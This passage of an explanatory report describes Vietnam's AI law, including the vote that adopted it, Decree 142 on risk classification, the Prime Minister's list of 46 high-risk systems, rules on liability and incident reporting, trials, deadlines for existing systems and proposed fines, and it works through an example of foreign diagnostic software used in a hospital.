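| Intellectual Property (amendments) | 432 | 438 | 98.6% | 91.33% |
| High Technology (revised) | 437 | 441 | 99.1% | 92.39% |
| Cybersecurity | 434 | 443 | 98.0% | 91.75% |
| Deposit Insurance (revised) | 448 | 449 | 99.8% | 94.71% |

About 39 deputies did not take part in the vote on the AI law, and five took part without voting in favour. Neither Hạ Chi nor VietnamPlus reports whether those five voted against or abstained, and the totals do not identify them.

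Hạ Chi reads the result as strong consensus that Vietnam needed the law. This is reasonable, because deputies had supported having an AI law at every earlier stage and no large group opposed it at the end. But the Assembly passed all five laws with at least 98% of those taking part, so the margin is weak evidence of opinion on this law in particular. Deputies also voted on the text as a whole, so one who still wanted a minimum age or help for displaced workers could vote for it anyway. The published totals do not show how Luyen or Nga voted. The specific disagreements on record about the AI bill come from the committees and the group discussions, when the drafters could still change the text.

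## How the disputed provisions work, and what the Government has decided since

When the law took effect on 1 March 2026, providers could not yet follow all of its risk rules. The Government issued the main implementing decree, No. 142/2026/ND-CP, on 30 April, and it took effect the next day. Digital Policy Alert's *Classification criteria for high and medium risk AI* dates the consultation on the decree to 9 February. The Prime Minister's list of high-risk systems, Decision No. 33/2026/QD-TTg, came out on 30 June and took effect on 15 August. The ministry's online portal for notices and incident reports opened on 28 August.

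### From classification to use

Article 9 of the adopted law defines three risk levels in terms close to those of the October drafts. A system is high-risk if it could do significant damage, for example to life, health or national security, and medium-risk if it could mislead users who do not realise they are dealing with AI. All other systems are low-risk.

Decree 142 narrows the two upper levels. The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) reports that these levels can exclude office tools, technical editing software, certain internal-use systems, some back-end processing, and AI for games, films and other creative work. The exclusion for internal use partly goes against the advice of the Assembly's science committee, which had warned of incidents in such systems. The website Index.vn adds that the decree's classification rules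 cover AI systems, and cover AI models only when they are components of a particular system. A company that trains a large language model therefore has nothing to classify until it or another business builds the model into a system.

Under Article 10, the provider classifies its own system before it goes into use. For a medium- or high-risk system, the provider prepares a file on the system's purpose, setting, affected users, main input data and risk controls, and notifies the Ministry of Science and Technology through the portal. Instead of writing a separate file, the provider of a system that uses personal data can submit the impact assessment that data protection law already requires. The portal issues an identification code and a confirmation automatically, so no official has to agree with the classification first.

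A provider that cannot determine a system's risk level may ask the ministry for guidance. A deployer can rely on the provider's classification, but if the deployer changes the system in a way that creates new or greater risk, the deployer and provider must classify it again.

Most official checks come later. Authorities inspect high-risk systems periodically or when they see signs of a violation. They review medium-risk systems through reports, sample checks or independent assessments, and check low-risk systems only after an incident or complaint, or when safety requires it. If they find a wrong or dishonest classification, they can order a reclassification, ask for more documents or suspend the system's use.

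High-risk systems also need the conformity assessment in Article 13 before use, and again after any significant change. The provider can carry out the assessment itself unless the Prime Minister has designated the system for compulsory certification by an outside body. A self-assessed system can reach the public before anyone outside the company has examined it, although the company remains responsible for the result.

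Article 14 adds continuing duties for the provider and the deployer. The provider must manage risks, control the quality of its data as far as technically possible, keep records and design the system so that people can supervise it and intervene. Nam Dương writes in *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?* that Decree 142 ties the provider's risk management to the system's purpose, scale of use and level of risk. The deployer must use the system only for its classified purpose and ensure that people can still intervene.

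Trade secrets have more protection before launch than after an accident. Article 14 protects source code and trade secrets, and the decree generally keeps raw training data out of the classification file. But Article 28 requires companies under inspection to hand over training data and logs if officials need them to find the cause of an incident. A provider would therefore have a weak case for withholding training data after an accident, even if it considered the data a trade secret. Article 31 requires officials to keep such material confidential, including training data, source code and algorithms.

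### The Prime Minister's list

Decision 33, which Deputy Prime Minister Ho Quoc Dung signed, lists 46 high-risk systems in six sectors. The table draws on the summary in Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) and Tilleke & Gibbins' law-firm note, *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

| Sector | Number of systems | Examples |
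|---|---|---|
| Transport | 31 | Highly autonomous driving, air traffic management, traffic signals |
| Ethnic and religious affairs | 7 | Ranking applications for state support, stopping benefits on suspicion of fraud |
| Education | 3 | Automatic examinations and ranking, monitoring of learners' behaviour |
| Health care | 2 | Surgical robots, automated machines that treat patients |
| Banking | 2 | High-value transactions and credit decisions without human approval |
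| Judicial proceedings | 1 | Large-scale biometric identification in public-interest civil cases |

Transport accounts for two-thirds of the list. Recruitment and insurance are not among the six sectors, although software in either field could seriously affect a person's rights and income.

Tilleke & Gibbins reads the decision to mean that only listed systems carry the high-risk duties. Rahmat Lim & Partners similarly says that a system must fit one of the list's descriptions. This reading would settle whether a system must be listed to count as high-risk, which the law left unclear. But the decision also refers back to the law's definition. The Government's online newspaper, Báo Điện tử Chính phủ, reports in *Danh mục hệ thống trí tuệ nhân tạo có rủi ro cao* (2026) that the decision identifies high-risk systems by the harm described in Article 9 and the decree, except for systems the decree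 excludes. The law firms' reading is more practical, because a provider can check a list more easily than predict how an official will judge "significant" damage. Still, a provider whose unlisted system could kill someone would be wise to ask the ministry for guidance.

Many entries cover a system only if nobody meaningfully reviews its output. A bank's lending software, for example, is high-risk if it grants loans by itself, but not if a credit officer independently approves each one. This gives banks a good reason to keep people involved, but also a reason to have an officer approve hundreds of recommendations a day without really examining them. Inspectors would have to look beyond the signature on each file to judge whether the approval was independent.

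### Example: a hospital with foreign diagnostic software

A Vietnamese hospital licenses software from a foreign company. The software reads chest scans and suggests a diagnosis to a radiologist, who makes the final decision. The foreign company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

Under Article 9 alone, the software looks high-risk, because a missed tumour can kill a patient. However, the health entries on the list cover surgical robots and machines that treat patients without medical staff confirming each relevant change in settings. Software that only suggests a diagnosis fits neither description. On the law firms' reading, it is not high-risk, and it is probably low-risk because the radiologist knows that the suggestion comes from AI. The table compares the hospital's current position with what it would be if the Prime Minister added such software to the list.

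| Step | Software not on the list | Software on the list | Depends on the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Provider classifies it, probably as low-risk | Provider classifies it as high-risk and prepares a file | Yes |
| Notice to the ministry | Not required for low risk | Required before use | Yes |
| Conformity assessment | Not required | By an outside body or the provider, as the list specifies | Yes |
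| Local representation | No duty under Article 14 | A contact point in Vietnam; also a commercial presence or authorised representative if certification is compulsory | Yes |
| Serious incident | Respond and report | Respond and report | No |
| Compensation | General civil law | Hospital pays first, even if everyone followed the rules | Yes |

Suppose a software update makes the system miss some tumours, and a patient's treatment starts too late. Article 12 requires the foreign company to fix, suspend or withdraw the system urgently and to notify the authorities. The hospital must record and report the incident and help resolve it. Decree 142 requires a preliminary report within 72 hours if the incident is urgent, or within five working days if it is serious but not urgent, and a follow-up report within 15 days. The company and the hospital must also preserve the relevant logs and data.

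The hospital may have to report the fault even if the radiologist notices it in time. Việt Nam News' English text, *Law on Artificial Intelligence (Part 1)*, defines a serious incident as one that "causes or is likely to cause significant damage" to life, health or other protected interests. If the same fault exposes patients' records, the hospital must also follow the reporting rules on personal data.

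Even off the list, the software is still subject to some special rules. Article 6 calls for stricter risk management in health care and lets ministries set requirements for their own sectors. In August 2026, for example, the State Bank proposed sorting the banking industry's AI systems into three risk levels, according to Dân trí's *Ứng dụng AI trong ngân hàng* (2026). If its levels differ from those in the AI law, a bank may have to classify the same system twice. The Assembly's committees had warned about this kind of overlap.

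### Who pays for the damage

Under Article 29, the deployer of a high-risk system must pay for damage even if everyone followed the rules, and can recover the money only from parties that have agreed to reimburse it. Tilleke & Gibbins describes this as strict liability that applies even when the provider has complied fully, but Article 29 makes the deployer, not the provider, pay first.

If the hospital's software were on the list, the patient could claim from a hospital in Vietnam instead of pursuing a company abroad. Article 29 would let the hospital recover the money only if its licence had a reimbursement clause. A large hospital group may be able to negotiate such a clause, but a provincial hospital that accepts a vendor's standard terms probably can't. The law encourages but does not require providers and deployers to take out liability insurance, so a small clinic might be unable to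 pay a large claim.

Under the special rule, the deployer does not have to pay if the damage was entirely the injured person's intentional fault, or if it resulted from force majeure or an emergency, unless another law provides otherwise. If someone hacks the system, the hacker is liable, and a hospital or provider whose fault let the hacker in shares that liability.

Under a different rule, anyone who violates the AI law and causes damage must pay compensation under civil law. In the example, Article 14 requires the company to test the update and review its risks. Proof that it had not done so could give the hospital a claim that its contract did not give it. The records that the science committee wanted to cut back could therefore determine who pays.

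The list affects patients' rights as well as companies' paperwork. While the diagnostic software remains off the list, this special protection does not apply, and the patient has to rely on general civil law.

### Trials, money and help for small firms

Controlled trials follow the Law on Science, Technology and Innovation, as Tilleke & Gibbins notes, with some additional rules in Article 21 of the AI law. The authorities review applications under a fast procedure, supervise the trial, and can stop it if it endangers safety or people's rights. They can ease the company's duties and can also use the results to recognise a conformity assessment, which makes the adopted text more generous than version 5.0 of the October draft. Under Decree 142, the concessions during a trial depend on the level of risk, the scale of use and the data involved. Cybersecurity and data protection law still apply.

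Trials are most useful to companies with listed systems, such as the maker of a surgical robot, which might avoid repeating expensive tests. They are less useful to the maker of a low-risk translation app because it has few duties for the authorities to reduce.

Article 22 gives the national AI fund more freedom than an ordinary state budget. The fund can accept the risk that projects will fail, move money as work progresses without waiting for a new budget year, and use shorter procedures for urgent or strategic projects. Its money comes from the state budget, donations and other lawful sources. VOV's *Vietnam to establish national AI development fund* reports that the Government's implementation plan, Decision No. 367, calls for the Ministry of Science and Technology to set up the fund in 2026–2027. Baker McKenzie reported that the October draft had a tighter target of 1 July 2026 for putting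 the fund into operation.

Under Article 25, start-ups and small and medium-sized firms can get help with the cost of conformity assessments, along with free document templates, self-assessment tools, training and advice. They also have priority for support from the fund. The article doesn't say how much of an assessment's cost the State will cover, and leaves the conditions to the Government. Since only high-risk systems need an assessment, the help with assessment costs will reach relatively few firms.

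The vouchers in the same article have a wider reach. Small firms, scientific organisations and research groups with workable projects can use them for computing power, shared data, testing platforms, technical advice, and language models in Vietnamese and minority languages. Their value will depend partly on what the State can offer. In March 2026 the Government included an AI database in its list of 20 national databases, according to Nhân Dân's *Artificial intelligence included in the list of 20 national databases*, but this does not ensure that the database holds data start-ups can use.

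The Government has also adopted larger aims for AI in a new national strategy to 2030, with a vision to 2045, which Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Chiến lược AI mới* (2026) reported on in September. The strategy shifts the emphasis from researching and applying AI to using it to transform the whole country. Article 19 requires the Prime Minister to review the strategy at least every three years and include indicators for measuring progress.

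### Deadlines for existing systems

Article 35 gives systems that were already operating on 1 March 2026 extra time to comply. The deadline is 1 September 2027 for systems in health, education and finance, and 1 March 2027 for all others. They can keep running until then, unless the authorities find a risk of serious damage and order them to stop.

The article gave no extra time to systems launched after 1 March 2026, even though their providers did not yet know which systems the Prime Minister would list. Under Decision 33, which addressed this problem, listed systems that were in operation before 15 August 2026 have the same two deadlines as older systems, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners. Listed systems launched in the six months after that date must comply by 1 March 2027. As a result, a surgical robot that entered service on 14 August 2026 has until September 2027, while one that entered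 service a day later has six months less.

Article 33 repeals the AI chapter of the Law on Digital Technology Industry, as Rajah & Tann Asia also notes, so companies do not have to follow two general sets of AI rules. That chapter applied for at most two months.

### Open questions and fines

In June 2026 Tilleke & Gibbins identified several gaps that made the law hard to comply with. There was still no list of high-risk systems and no guidance on conducting conformity assessments. Providers also had to submit notices through a portal that did not exist. Decree 142 had transitional provisions for this period, but the Government had announced no formal alternative for submitting the notices.

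The Government has since closed some of these gaps. Decision 33 supplies the list and specifies who must assess each system, although neither law firm describes any testing method in it. The ministry opened the portal on 28 August. According to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026), companies can use it to register for trials, submit classification notices and report incidents, and the public can see assessment results and the action taken against violations.

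The position of foreign providers is less clear. Tilleke & Gibbins pointed out that Decree 142 does not explain how the requirement for a commercial presence or representative applies to services from abroad. Decision 33 lists the systems that need certification, but a company that runs its software on servers in another country may still not know what counts as supplying a system in Vietnam. The list to be made under Article 16 could matter even more to such a company, because that article requires important AI applications in essential sectors to run on national AI infrastructure and leaves it to the Prime Minister to name them.

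Baker McKenzie noted in 2025 that the Government would also have to issue a decree on sanctions before anyone could enforce fines under the law. The science ministry has drafted a decree for the digital technology industry with a maximum fine of 200 million dong (about US$7,600) for organisations and half that for individuals, according to Index.vn. It is unclear whether the draft covers violations of the AI law. If it does, the maximum for organisations would be a tenth of the fixed amount in the bill the Government submitted to the Assembly.

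The Ministry of Public Security has proposed separate penalties for using AI to create and spread false content. Việt Nam News' *Using AI, deepfake technologies to create and spread fake news* (2026) reported in May that the penalties were part of a draft decree on cybersecurity and personal data. Some forged videos would fall under both that decree and Article 7 of the AI law, so officials would need to know which penalty to apply. Article 12 gives the authorities a stronger power that does not depend on either draft. They can order a company to suspend or withdraw a dangerous system after a serious incident.
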